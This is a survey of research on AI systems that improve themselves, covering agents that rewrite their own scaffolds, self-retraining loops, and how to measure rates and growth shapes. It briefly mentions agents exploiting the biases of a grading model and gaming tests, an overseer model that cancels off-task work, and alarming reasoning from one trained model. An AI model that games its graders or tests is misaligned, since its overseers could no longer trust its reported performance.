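# Measured rates of self-improvement in AI systems: scaffolding, weight changes and the shape of benchmark growth

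## What it means for an AI system to improve itself, and how a rate is stated

An AI system improves itself when it helps produce a better version of itself. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". It stayed mostly theoretical for decades. Large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, brought it into engineering practice, because a model that can write code can also rewrite the code that runs it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers on the subject from 2024 to mid-2026, 74% of them from 2026. They complain that the field's vocabulary (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) doesn't distinguish between projects with very different ambitions.

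### The parts of a coding agent

A coding agent, for example, might take a program and a bug report from a user and return an edit to the code that fixes the bug. The agent is built around a language model. The model's *weights* are the numbers inside it, many billions in a large model, and only further training changes them. The *prompt* is the text the model receives, which includes standing instructions, the bug report and some of the program's code.

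On its own, the model only returns text and cannot open a file or run the program. The *scaffold* is everything around the weights that lets the model act: the prompts, the tools (a file search, a terminal), a memory of earlier attempts, and control code that calls the model repeatedly and determines when to stop. Many authors call it a "harness". In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the agent at time t as a pair, A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. They define self-improvement as a lasting change to θ or Σ that results from the agent's own activity, which excludes notes that the agent makes during one repair and then loses.

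A *verifier* is whatever scores an attempt. For the coding agent it is normally a test suite, a set of small programs that run the repaired software and report pass or fail. In mathematics it can be a proof checker, and where no mechanical check exists, a second language model may grade the work. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for checks with a guarantee of soundness and call the rest "judges". The difference matters because an agent that optimises against a judge may exploit the judge's biases. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with a way of scoring them, such as 100 known faults and their tests. An agent that repairs 20 of those faults scores 20%.

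A self-improvement loop runs in *rounds*. In each round, the *improver* proposes a change to the agent, the changed agent attempts some tasks, the verifier scores the attempts, and the loop keeps or discards the change. The change might be a line in the prompt, a new search tool or a new set of weights. The improver can be a separate program or the agent itself, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code.

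### Four claims that need different evidence

Suppose that after twenty rounds the agent repairs 50 of the 100 faults instead of 20. "The agent improved itself" could mean that it got better at repairing faults, that it made the changes itself, that it kept its changes and added to them each round, or that it is now better at improving agents. People confuse these meanings, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

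Getting better at the task is the easiest kind of improvement to show, but it is still easy to measure wrongly. If 100 variants of the agent each have a true success rate of 50% and each is tested on 60 faults, the best will score about 66% through luck alone. Reporting the score that was used to pick the best variant will therefore show progress where there was none. The remedy is to test the chosen variant on *held-out tasks*, which played no part in choosing which changes to keep. Spending also needs a limit, because an agent that makes ten attempts per fault will usually beat one that makes two.

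Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, took both precautions with AIDE², a loop that rewrites the code of a machine-learning research agent. They gave every version the same dollar budget, then tested the selected versions on four benchmarks that had not influenced the selection. The final version beat the starting version on all four.

A system that modifies itself may still rely on people to improve. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could modify its own problem-solving rules, but its successes depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and pruned the bad rules by hand. Ren and colleagues therefore want studies to state how much human help a loop received, and what kind. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, proposes testing whether a part of the old system contributed to its successor by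 altering that part and checking whether the successor comes out different.

AIDE² is not a clear-cut case of self-improvement. Its loop ran for eight days without human intervention, but the improver throughout was a separate agent that engineers had built. That agent ran on a more capable model (Claude Opus 4.7) than the agent it was revising (Gemini 3 Flash). At the scale of a whole laboratory, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that several companies report that AI generates most of their new code, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

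*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes local improvement, which changes behaviour within one episode and is then lost, from persistent adaptation, which carries over into later work. To show that gains persist and accumulate, researchers have to publish the score at every round, because the final score alone doesn't show an earlier collapse or a long climb that was later lost.

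*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) had models with fixed weights play board games for 20 rounds. Between rounds, each model wrote tools, strategies and notes for its successors to use. In Go, Claude Opus 5's score rose substantially, then dropped sharply at the last checkpoint because of an error in a tool it had made. Several other models stayed near their starting scores with the same feedback and number of chances. A single run is also weak evidence about a self-improvement loop. The main AIDE² run accepted seven rewrites, while two other complete runs of the same protocol accepted two and four.

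Talk of an intelligence explosion rests on the claim that the improved system is better at *improving*. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Roman Yampolskiy's classification, which uses this criterion to distinguish weak from strong recursive self-improvement. The weak form raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, while the strong form raises the ability to improve.

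Neither a rising score on fault repair nor a faster climb to a fixed target can establish the strong kind of self-improvement. An agent at 40% will reach 50% sooner than an agent at 20% because it starts closer. Sunehag therefore asks whether the successor can make a *comparable further* improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger one with the same resources. In practice, this means giving the old and new improvers the same starting agent and the same budget, then comparing what they produce. Srikanth and colleagues ran such a comparison, which they call an ignition test, with three runs for each improver, and judged the result inconclusive.

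### Points per what?

A rate is a gain divided by a unit such as days or proposed rewrites, and the choice of unit can change the ranking of systems. In the AIDE² run, the grade on the tasks used for selection rose from 0.703 to 0.778, which is about 0.011 per accepted rewrite, 0.0008 per proposed rewrite, or 0.009 per day. The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. A chart of the grade against accepted rewrites would space them evenly, so it would not show that the first two arrived within six steps and the other five took 79 more.

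Points per round is a suitable measure for comparing loops with the same number of rounds, but it ignores how much each round costs. In the harder of two chess settings, Singh and colleagues measured the share of available points that each model won in held-out games. Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% over the last five checkpoints, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from near 0% to 36.9%. Over 20 rounds, both gained a little under two percentage points per round. But on a combined curve for chess, Go and Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol gained at a rate of 298 points per $1,000 of learning cost, compared with 57 for Claude Fable 5, although Fable 5 still finished with the highest score of all the models.

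(A rate of 298 points on a scale that stops at 100 is possible because the learning cost far less than $1,000. Thirty points for $100 is the same rate as 300 points for $1,000.)

The average rate also depends on where the measurement stops. Once a score levels off, further spending adds cost but no gain, so the rate keeps falling for as long as the experiment runs. Singh and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the scores and take the rate at the first checkpoint where the curve has made 90% of its total rise. They count the cost of the practice games and of writing revisions, including rejected ones. Because the rate uses dollars as a stand-in for computation, it would double if the provider halved its prices, even with no change in the agent.

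Points per month is the unit that matters to anyone who has to prepare for the results, but it mixes the most causes, since more people, more chips and better methods all raise it. Suppose that the coding agent gains 5 points with every doubling of computing power, and that its owner doubles the computing power every six months. Its score then rises at a steady monthly rate, adding 10 points a year, while the gain per unit of computing power halves every six months.

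Sunehag points out that progress can speed up on the calendar while each comparable advance takes more total work. Shifting work from people to machines can have a similar effect. Each improvement then takes less human effort and more computation, and the calendar rate rises if human effort was the bottleneck. Outsiders can rarely separate these causes at the leading companies because, as Sarma and colleagues note, no one systematically reports how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments or how far model improvements trace back to ideas from AI.

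### Log-odds

Percentage points have a trouble of their own near the ends of the scale. Going from 80% to 95% is only 15 points, but it removes three-quarters of the remaining failures. *Log-odds* give such changes more weight. The odds of success are successes divided by failures, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are −1.39 at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), 0 at 50% (1 to 1), +1.39 at 80% (4 to 1) and +2.94 at 95% (19 to 1).

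| Change in score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | 30 | 1.39 |
| 50% to 80% | 30 | 1.39 |
| 80% to 95% | 15 | 1.56 |

If an agent took ten rounds over each of these changes, its rate of improvement in the last stretch would have halved when measured in points but risen slightly when measured in log-odds. Neither is the one true rate, because the two units measure different things. Points count repaired faults, which is what users care about. Log-odds measure proportional changes in the odds, and are often a better guide to whether the underlying ability is still growing.

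Log-odds amplify noise in scores near 0% and 100%. On a benchmark of 100 faults, one extra repair at 50% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, and one extra repair at 95% adds 0.23, nearly six times as much. At exactly 0% or 100%, the formula gives minus or plus infinity. A score of zero in a small sample is also weak evidence of an agent's ability, since an agent with a true success rate of 22% will fail twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. If five of the 100 tests reject correct repairs, an agent that doesn't game the tests can't score above 95%, and its log-odds will level off there whatever its ability.

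### Shapes of growth

A single rate describes one stretch of a curve. The curve's shape determines whether the rate rises, stays constant or falls, and most of the argument about self-improvement concerns five shapes. In the formulas, y is the measure of performance, t is time (or rounds, or money), a is the starting value, and L is an upper limit.

| Shape | Formula | What it means |
|---|---|---|
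| Linear | y = a + bt | the same gain, b, in every period |
| Exponential | y = a·e^(kt) | the same percentage gain in every period; y doubles every ln 2/k |
| Hyperbolic | y = a/(1 − t/T) | each doubling takes half as long as the last; y becomes infinite at time T |
| Logistic | y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | an S-curve: fastest at time m, when y is half of L, then slowing |
| Approach to a ceiling | y = L − (L − a)·e^(−kt) | the same fraction of the remaining gap closes in every period |

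Exponential growth involves feedback, since the gain per period is proportional to the level reached. Hyperbolic growth has stronger feedback because the gain is proportional to the square of the level, so the percentage rate keeps rising. If the first doubling takes eight months, the next takes four, then two, then one, and infinitely many doublings fit inside sixteen months. No real system can keep doubling like this, so a hyperbolic fit can describe only a limited period. A percentage score cannot grow exponentially for long either, because it stops at 100. This is one reason to use open-ended measures such as time horizons, which are based on the length of task a model can complete, and capability indices, which combine many benchmarks into one number.

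The logistic curve is closely tied to log-odds. If a score has a limit of 100% and its log-odds rise by a constant amount per month, the score itself traces a logistic curve. Far below its limit, a logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential one, which is why fitting curves to early data so often leaves the question open. Sunehag expects S-shaped progress from individual methods, which spread slowly, then pay off quickly, then run short of uses, after which a new way of organising the work can start another climb. The curve that Singh and colleagues fitted is a relative:

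S(C) = S₀ + A · C^h / (C^h + C₅₀^h)

Here C is the money spent so far, S₀ is the starting score, A is the total rise, C₅₀ is the cost at which half of that rise has happened, and h controls how abrupt the rise is. The score follows an exact logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of cost. With h = 1, total spending must increase ninefold to get from half of the rise to 90% of it.

Growth toward a ceiling causes the most confusion. It slows over time, but its formula also contains an exponential and authors sometimes call it "exponential", so a reader who saw only that word in a summary would think the growth was speeding up. If the coding agent starts at 20% with a ceiling of 80% and closes half of the remaining gap every five rounds, it scores 50% after five rounds, 65% after ten and 72.5% after fifteen. Its gains fall from 30 points to 15 and then 7.5, and the distance to the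 ceiling shrinks exponentially. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) contains a case of this kind. It models a language model that trains on its own output, and describes its abilities to solve problems and to check solutions with exponential decay functions that settle at fixed limits.

Quality plausibly has a ceiling when a loop changes only the scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes that any fixed set of weights has a limit on quality that no scaffold built by the model can exceed. From this assumption, it argues formally that growth levels off once rewrites stop opening up new kinds of programs to try. It also warns that fixed weights alone are not enough to show that a given loop has reached the levelling stage.

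## Systems that rewrite their own scaffold

The quickest way for an AI system to change itself is to edit its scaffold. A scaffold is mostly text files, which a model that can program can edit. Ren and colleagues say these changes are usually faster than retraining the weights and easier to undo. The weights stay fixed, so any gain must come from making better use of the same model.

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it can prove that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic software, so the practical systems built much later test each rewrite instead.

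An early system of this kind was the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2023. STOP revises a program that uses a language model to solve problems, based on how good the program's solutions are. The test problems were small algorithmic tasks such as 3-SAT (deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once). Skill at such tasks doesn't obviously make a program better at rewriting itself. Coding agents are a closer match because they are made of code and their normal job is to edit code. In 2025, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (*A Self-Improving Coding Agent*) and Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Darwin Gödel Machine*) built coding agents that edit their own code.

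### One round of the loop

Zhang and colleagues started with a deliberately simple agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. It had two tools: a terminal, and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) then ran for 80 rounds, each of which produced one new version of the agent:

1. The loop chooses a parent from its archive of earlier versions, by a lottery that favours high scores.
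2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, examines a task that the parent failed. It receives the parent's code, the log of the attempt, the failed repair and the test results, and it writes up one general improvement as a feature request.
3. The parent carries out the request. For the agent this is an ordinary programming job, except that the code to change is its own.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A version that scores above 40% and ranks among the top two attempts a further 140.
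5. The loop stores every child that runs and can still edit code, including children that score below their parents, and discards the rest. About half of the children survived.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from open-source Python projects, with tests that check each repair. The benchmark has faults, and the main test was also narrower than the full benchmark because the first 60 tasks all came from two projects, Django and Sphinx.

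The test results that o1 receives include SWE-bench's private tests, which are hidden from the agent while it works on a repair. An edit could therefore have contained answers to particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

In SICA, a system built by Robeyns and colleagues, the agent itself looks through the archive, decides what to improve without a separate diagnostician, and makes the change, which can take about an hour. About every 30 seconds, a second model checks whether the agent is stuck or off task, and it can cancel the work.

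DGM cannot edit its archive or the random draw that selects which agent to modify next. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, also let the agent rewrite the procedure that makes the modifications. Another variant, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, evolves the evaluators along with the agents, but its team called the work preliminary, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026).

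### Building on the best version or on many

SICA stores all its versions but always lets the best one so far write the next. To decide which is best, it computes a utility for each task, where cost counts up to $10 and time up to 300 seconds:

utility = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

Running out of time halves the agent's utility. Under this formula, cutting a minute from the average task raises utility as much as gaining ten points of benchmark score, so SICA can accept a version that solves no more tasks than its predecessor but solves them faster.

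DGM's lottery gives every version that hasn't reached a perfect score some chance of becoming a parent. For a version with success rate α and n working children, the weight in the lottery is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The first factor favors versions with high scores, and the second favors those with few working children. A childless version at 50% has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless version at 20%. Once the stronger version has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two have roughly equal chances of being selected. The weighting is meant to give versions that score poorly now a chance of selection, in case they contain something useful for later.

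Zhang and colleagues compared the lottery with two other rules for choosing which version to build on. With the full system, the agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50.0%. It reached 39.7% when the loop always built on the best version, as SICA does, and 23.0% when the loop kept only the latest working version, because one bad edit makes the agent worse at writing the next. On a 50-exercise subset of Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, the score started at 14.0% and ended at 38.0% with the full system, 30.0% when building on the best version and 14.0% when keeping only the latest.

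Another variant kept the archive but had the starting agent write every edit. It reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, so 19 of the 30 points gained didn't require the agent writing the edits to improve.

The runs in these comparisons had unequal budgets. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the run with only the latest version and the run with a fixed improver cost about $10,000 each. Fewer of their children could still edit code (32.5%, against 51.3%), which probably explains most of the difference in cost, since a child that fails the first ten tasks gets no further testing. Still, the full system had more working versions to choose from and spent about twice as much. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The gaps on Polyglot, of eight points or more, are large compared with that spread.

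### Better evidence for each edit

DGM bases each edit on a single failed task, and a single failure may be an accident. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, give the improver more to compare. Their system (MGM) sometimes shows it one failure, as DGM does, and sometimes two of the parent's attempts at different tasks, since a recurring mistake is more likely to be a defect in the agent. It can also show how a version from another branch of the family tree handled the same task as the parent. If that version succeeded, the parent has to work out what it did differently and write its own equivalent, because MGM doesn't copy code between versions.

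The attempts are already in the archive, so the comparisons need no extra test runs. MGM steers its versions towards tasks that at least one version has failed, so that there is something to compare.

Liu and colleagues support the design with a simple mathematical model. A scaffold has L parts, d of them faulty, and each task depends on k parts. The agent solves a task only if all k are sound, which has a probability of

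((L − d)/L)^k

A failed task shows only that at least one of the parts it depends on is faulty. If a task depends on ten parts and one is faulty, a random guess has a one in ten chance of finding it. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two parts with the first, the chance rises to one in two.

In simulations with this model, MGM beat DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the system that MGM extends. But the simulations assumed that comparisons make a correct fix more likely. When Liu and colleagues removed that assumption, MGM did no better than the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Experiments are needed to test whether a language model draws the right lesson from two logs.

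The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. On a 60-task Polyglot subset, MGM raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same number of edits and test runs. MGM reached 79.7% without comparisons across tasks and 74.6% without comparisons across branches. Either kind of comparison alone therefore gave about the same result as no comparisons, and the large gain appeared only with both. This result is a little surprising and worth replicating. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that expense limited the number of independent runs.

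### Making tools during a task

In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that writes its own tools while it works on a repair, instead of improving over rounds. It begins every task with only a terminal, and each tool is a script that it saves and then runs. The researchers built it by making two changes to mini-SWE-agent, an existing agent of about 100 lines. They explained how to write a tool in the opening prompt, and they used a short message after every step to prompt the agent to consider whether a new tool would help.

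The agent discards its tools when the task ends, so it doesn't meet Ren and colleagues' definition of self-improvement, which requires a lasting change. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools for later tasks, which would bring the agent closer to meeting that definition.

The repeated reminder seems to help. On 50 tasks with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 62% without custom tools, 64% with only the opening instructions, and 76% with the reminder as well. It made only slightly more tools with the reminder (3.28 per task instead of 2.92), so the extra gain, if real, came from better-chosen tools. But on all 500 tasks, the full system gained only 4.8 points over mini-SWE-agent, compared with 14 points on the 50 tasks, so the small sample probably exaggerates the effect.

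### How large the gains are

| System | Model | Benchmark | Start | End | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for reasoning | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 17% | 53% | 15 rounds, about $7,000 |
| DGM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% | 80 rounds, about $22,000, two weeks |
| DGM | o3-mini, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the edits | Polyglot, all 225 tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% | 80 rounds |
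| Live-SWE-agent | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified, all 500 tasks | 70.6% | 75.4% | no search beforehand; $0.68 per task, up from $0.56 |
| Live-SWE-agent | Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Verified, all 500 tasks | 74.2% | 77.4% | no search beforehand; $0.48 per task, up from $0.46 |
| MGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% | 24 edits, 200 test runs, 96 hours on eight H100 chips |
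| MGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% | 24 edits, 200 test runs, 40 hours on eight H100 chips |

The table is not a ranking, because the models and tasks differ. Xia and colleagues compare Live-SWE-agent (65.0%), DGM (53.3%) and SICA (50.0%) on one 60-task subset, but they took the DGM and SICA scores from earlier work instead of running those systems themselves.

A large gain can mean that the starting scaffold was poor. OpenHands, a hand-designed agent, scored 51.0% with the same model on the same 200 tasks where DGM reached 50.0%. DGM's search took two weeks to match what engineers had already built, which is impressive as automation but doesn't show that the search can outdo them. Robeyns and colleagues stopped every SICA attempt after five minutes, which they say probably lowered the starting scores. Part of SICA's climb from 17% to 53% therefore reflects the agent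 learning to finish in time.

Live-SWE-agent's gains are much smaller than DGM's, only partly because it started from a high score. In log-odds, which adjust for there being less room to improve near 100%, it gained 0.24 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, compared with 1.39 for DGM. Newer models may need less help from a scaffold, since mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a terminal and still solves 70.6% of the tasks.

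Selection bias also inflates some of the final scores, because they were measured on the same tasks that guided the search. DGM's best Polyglot version scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided its selection and 30.7% on the full benchmark. MGM's Polyglot result held up better, at 93.3% on all 225 exercises.

### What the successful edits changed

Many of the edits fixed obvious shortcomings in the starting agent. DGM changed its editor so that it could show a chosen range of lines and replace one piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file. SICA started with the same weakness and soon wrote better editing tools. In round 9 it added a tool that parses the code's structure to find where a given name is defined. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that this tool worked well partly because their benchmarks were mostly in Python.

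Other edits changed how the agent approaches a task. One DGM version checks its repair before submitting it. If the repair is empty or changes only test files, the agent restores the original code and tries again with a note about what went wrong, up to three attempts in total. Further edits had the agent produce several candidate repairs and ask another model to pick the best, or consider earlier attempts when making new ones.

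These habits cost money, and extra attempts can raise an agent's score without making it better at programming. Zhang and colleagues confirm that their stronger agents cost more to run than the starting agent, although some expensive versions did worse than cheaper ones. A comparison at equal cost per task would show how much of the 30-point gain came from the extra attempts.

Live-SWE-agent's tools are often small conveniences. The standard terminal command for replacing text gives no warning when the text isn't there, so an agent can mistake a failed edit for a successful one. The agent's own editing tool reports whether the replacement worked. Its search tool skips irrelevant folders and shows only the first 20 matches, which keeps the model's input short. A few tools do a single job, such as decoding files in MARC, a format for library catalogues.

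### The curves by round

Robeyns and colleagues published the score of every SICA version. The second benchmark below, LiveCodeBench, consists of competition-style programming problems. Scores are percentages.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 17 | 14 | 17 | 22 | 38 | 30 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 47 | 46 | 44 | 44 | 27 | 53 | 51 |
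| LiveCodeBench | 65 | 62 | 58 | 64 | 54 | 59 | 64 | 58 | 64 | 61 | 66 | 70 | 64 | 61 | 67 | 71 |

On SWE-bench, almost nothing happens for three rounds. The score then jumps to 38%, makes no further progress until round 9, jumps to 47%, and stalls again until round 14. With 50 tasks, the standard error of a score near 40% is about seven points, so most of the movement between neighbouring rounds could be chance. The overall rise is too large for that. (Fifty pass-or-fail tasks should produce only even percentages, so the odd ones suggest repeated runs or missing results.)

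The fall to 27% in round 13 did little harm because SICA used an earlier, better version to write round 14. SICA's LiveCodeBench score rose only six points from start to finish, and for most of the run it was at or below where it started.

SICA barely improved on harder reasoning questions. Robeyns and colleagues ran the loop on AIME (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), with o3-mini available as a helper. o3-mini alone scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond, whereas the starting agent averaged 76% across the two. The agent often passed the question to o3-mini, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the agent's added reasoning steps interfered. They also found that early ideas shaped later ones, so a run that began with a poor idea tended to keep producing variations on it.

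DGM's best agent descends from two versions, at rounds 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. A rule that always builds on the best version would probably have abandoned both. Because the best agent came after the second dip, the search was still finding gains in the last third of the run. When the starting agent wrote every edit, the gains came early and then tapered off. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of the work for general readers, claims that such systems improve more with more computing power. One 80-round run on SWE-bench can't show how long that would last, and Zhang and colleagues leave the question open.

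Late gains don't necessarily mean that the improver has got better. Consider a case in Liu and colleagues' model where a scaffold has 20 parts, ten of them faulty, and each task depends on five parts. Repairing five faults raises the success rate from 3% to 24%, and repairing the other five raises it to 100%. The score accelerates even if every repair takes the same amount of work, because many tasks fail until the last few faults are repaired.

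### Whether the gains carry over

A scaffold that has only adapted to one model's quirks or one benchmark's tasks should lose its advantage on other models or benchmarks. Zhang et al. and Liu et al. tested this by freezing the evolved scaffold and changing the model or the benchmark.

| Scaffold from | Tested on | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM on SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
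| | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| | Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| DGM on Polyglot, o3-mini | SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| MGM on SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| | SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| MGM on Polyglot, Qwen3.6 | SWE-bench Pro (harder, larger projects) | 16.7% | 26.7% |
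| | SWE-bench Multilingual (nine languages) | 41.7% | 55.0% |

Every row shows some gain, but the sizes vary greatly. The scaffold that DGM evolved on SWE-bench, without using any Polyglot tasks, slightly more than doubled the Polyglot score. With the scaffold it evolved on Polyglot, the two Claude models solved about three more exercises out of 225, too few to distinguish from luck. Zhang and colleagues count the two Claude results as evidence that the gains generalise across models, which seems generous.

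The largest gains in the table came partly from replacing a starting scaffold that evidently suited the model badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor with DGM's starting scaffold, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro began well below Qwen3.6, the much smaller model that MGM had used for its search. Gains on one benchmark also don't always carry over to another. The scaffold that the Huxley-Gödel Machine evolved on Polyglot did slightly worse on SWE-bench Pro than the one it started from.

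Live-SWE-agent starts afresh on every task, so it has no evolved scaffold to transfer, but how well its method works depends on the model. All four models that Xia and colleagues tested on the full SWE-bench Verified set gained 3.2 to 4.8 points, but the weaker GPT-5-Nano fell from 44% to 14% on a 50-task subset. It didn't understand what the custom tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

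## Systems that retrain their own weights

A system can retrain its model instead of editing its scaffold. Ren and colleagues call this the more stable route because the improvement is stored in the weights and can carry over to many tasks.

The loop looks much like the ones in the last section, with a training run in place of a code edit:

1. A person, or the model itself, supplies a batch of problems.
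2. The model attempts each problem several times.
3. A verifier scores the attempts.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely.
5. The retrained model starts the next round.

Step 4 takes two common forms. The simpler one discards the failures and *fine-tunes* the model on the successes, continuing its training as if a person had written those answers as examples. The other is reinforcement learning, which also uses the failures. A common version compares several attempts at the same problem, then makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. A problem that the model always or never solves has no effect, because all the attempts are equally good. The loop therefore needs a steady supply of hard problems that the model can sometimes solve, and these have to get harder as the model improves.

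These loops differ most in where their scores come from. Some rely on an outside check, such as running a program or comparing an answer with one that a person wrote. In others, the model judges its own work, and training carries its errors in judgment into its weights.

STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner", is an early example of a model trained on its own reasoning. Eric Zelikman, who later built STOP, and colleagues published it in 2022. People supplied the questions and answers, and the model wrote out its reasoning on each question. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer. When the model failed, they showed it the answer and had it try again to write reasoning that led there.

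*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, describes a method of self-training without known answers. After initial training on human examples, a model answered open-ended requests, graded its own answers, and trained to prefer those it graded highly. Both its answers and its grading improved over three rounds.

### Loops with an outside check

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system that trains a model to write its own study notes. The model reads a passage and lists facts that follow from it. A copy of the model trains briefly on the list, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its answers are compared with reference answers, which provide an external check. SEAL tries five lists per passage and fine-tunes the model on the one that helped most, so over the rounds the model learns to write notes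 that are easier to learn from.

Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of 50 passages each on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table gives the share of questions the model answered correctly when it learned one passage at a time and when it learned 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's notes, before the loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
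| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's notes, after two rounds | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The loop accounts for about half of the total gain on single passages (7.3 of 14.3 points) but only a quarter on 200 passages (2.8 of 11.1). The rest came simply from training on notes. Rounds after the second added little, and Zweiger and colleagues suspect that the model had quickly settled on one style of note, made up of small, easily learned facts. The method is also slow, because scoring each list of notes requires training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

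SEAL still needs people to write the passages and questions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to both invent and solve problems, and a Python interpreter to check the answers. Each problem starts as a program and an input, which Python runs to get the output. The solver then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples, which Python tests on examples the solver hasn't seen. The loop starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged. It rejects new programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.

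To keep the problems at a useful level, the loop rewards the model for inventing problems that it sometimes fails. If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the reward for the problem is

reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

The formula gives the highest scores to the hardest problems that are still solvable. With eight attempts, a problem solved once scores 0.875, one solved seven times scores 0.125, and one never solved scores zero.

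Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming. None of the test problems came from the loop.

| Model size (weights) | Coding | Mathematics | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2% to 54.9% | 18.8% to 26.5% | 35.0% to 40.7% |
| 7 billion | 56.6% to 61.6% | 23.9% to 39.1% | 40.2% to 50.4% |
| 14 billion | 60.0% to 63.6% | 20.2% to 43.0% | 40.1% to 53.3% |

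Mathematics improved far more than coding, although every training problem was a coding problem. Models of the same size that other groups had trained on human-written coding problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. Some of the individual tests are small, though. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the 7-billion-parameter model's rise from 6.7% to 20.0% means it solved six problems instead of two.

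On tasks like those in the loop, the smallest model levelled off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The two larger models started with almost the same average score, so a lower starting score can't explain why the largest gained more.

Python checks only the answer, so the model's reasoning can take any form. When Zhao and colleagues trained a Llama model this way, it occasionally produced reasoning they found alarming, and they call for work on safer training.

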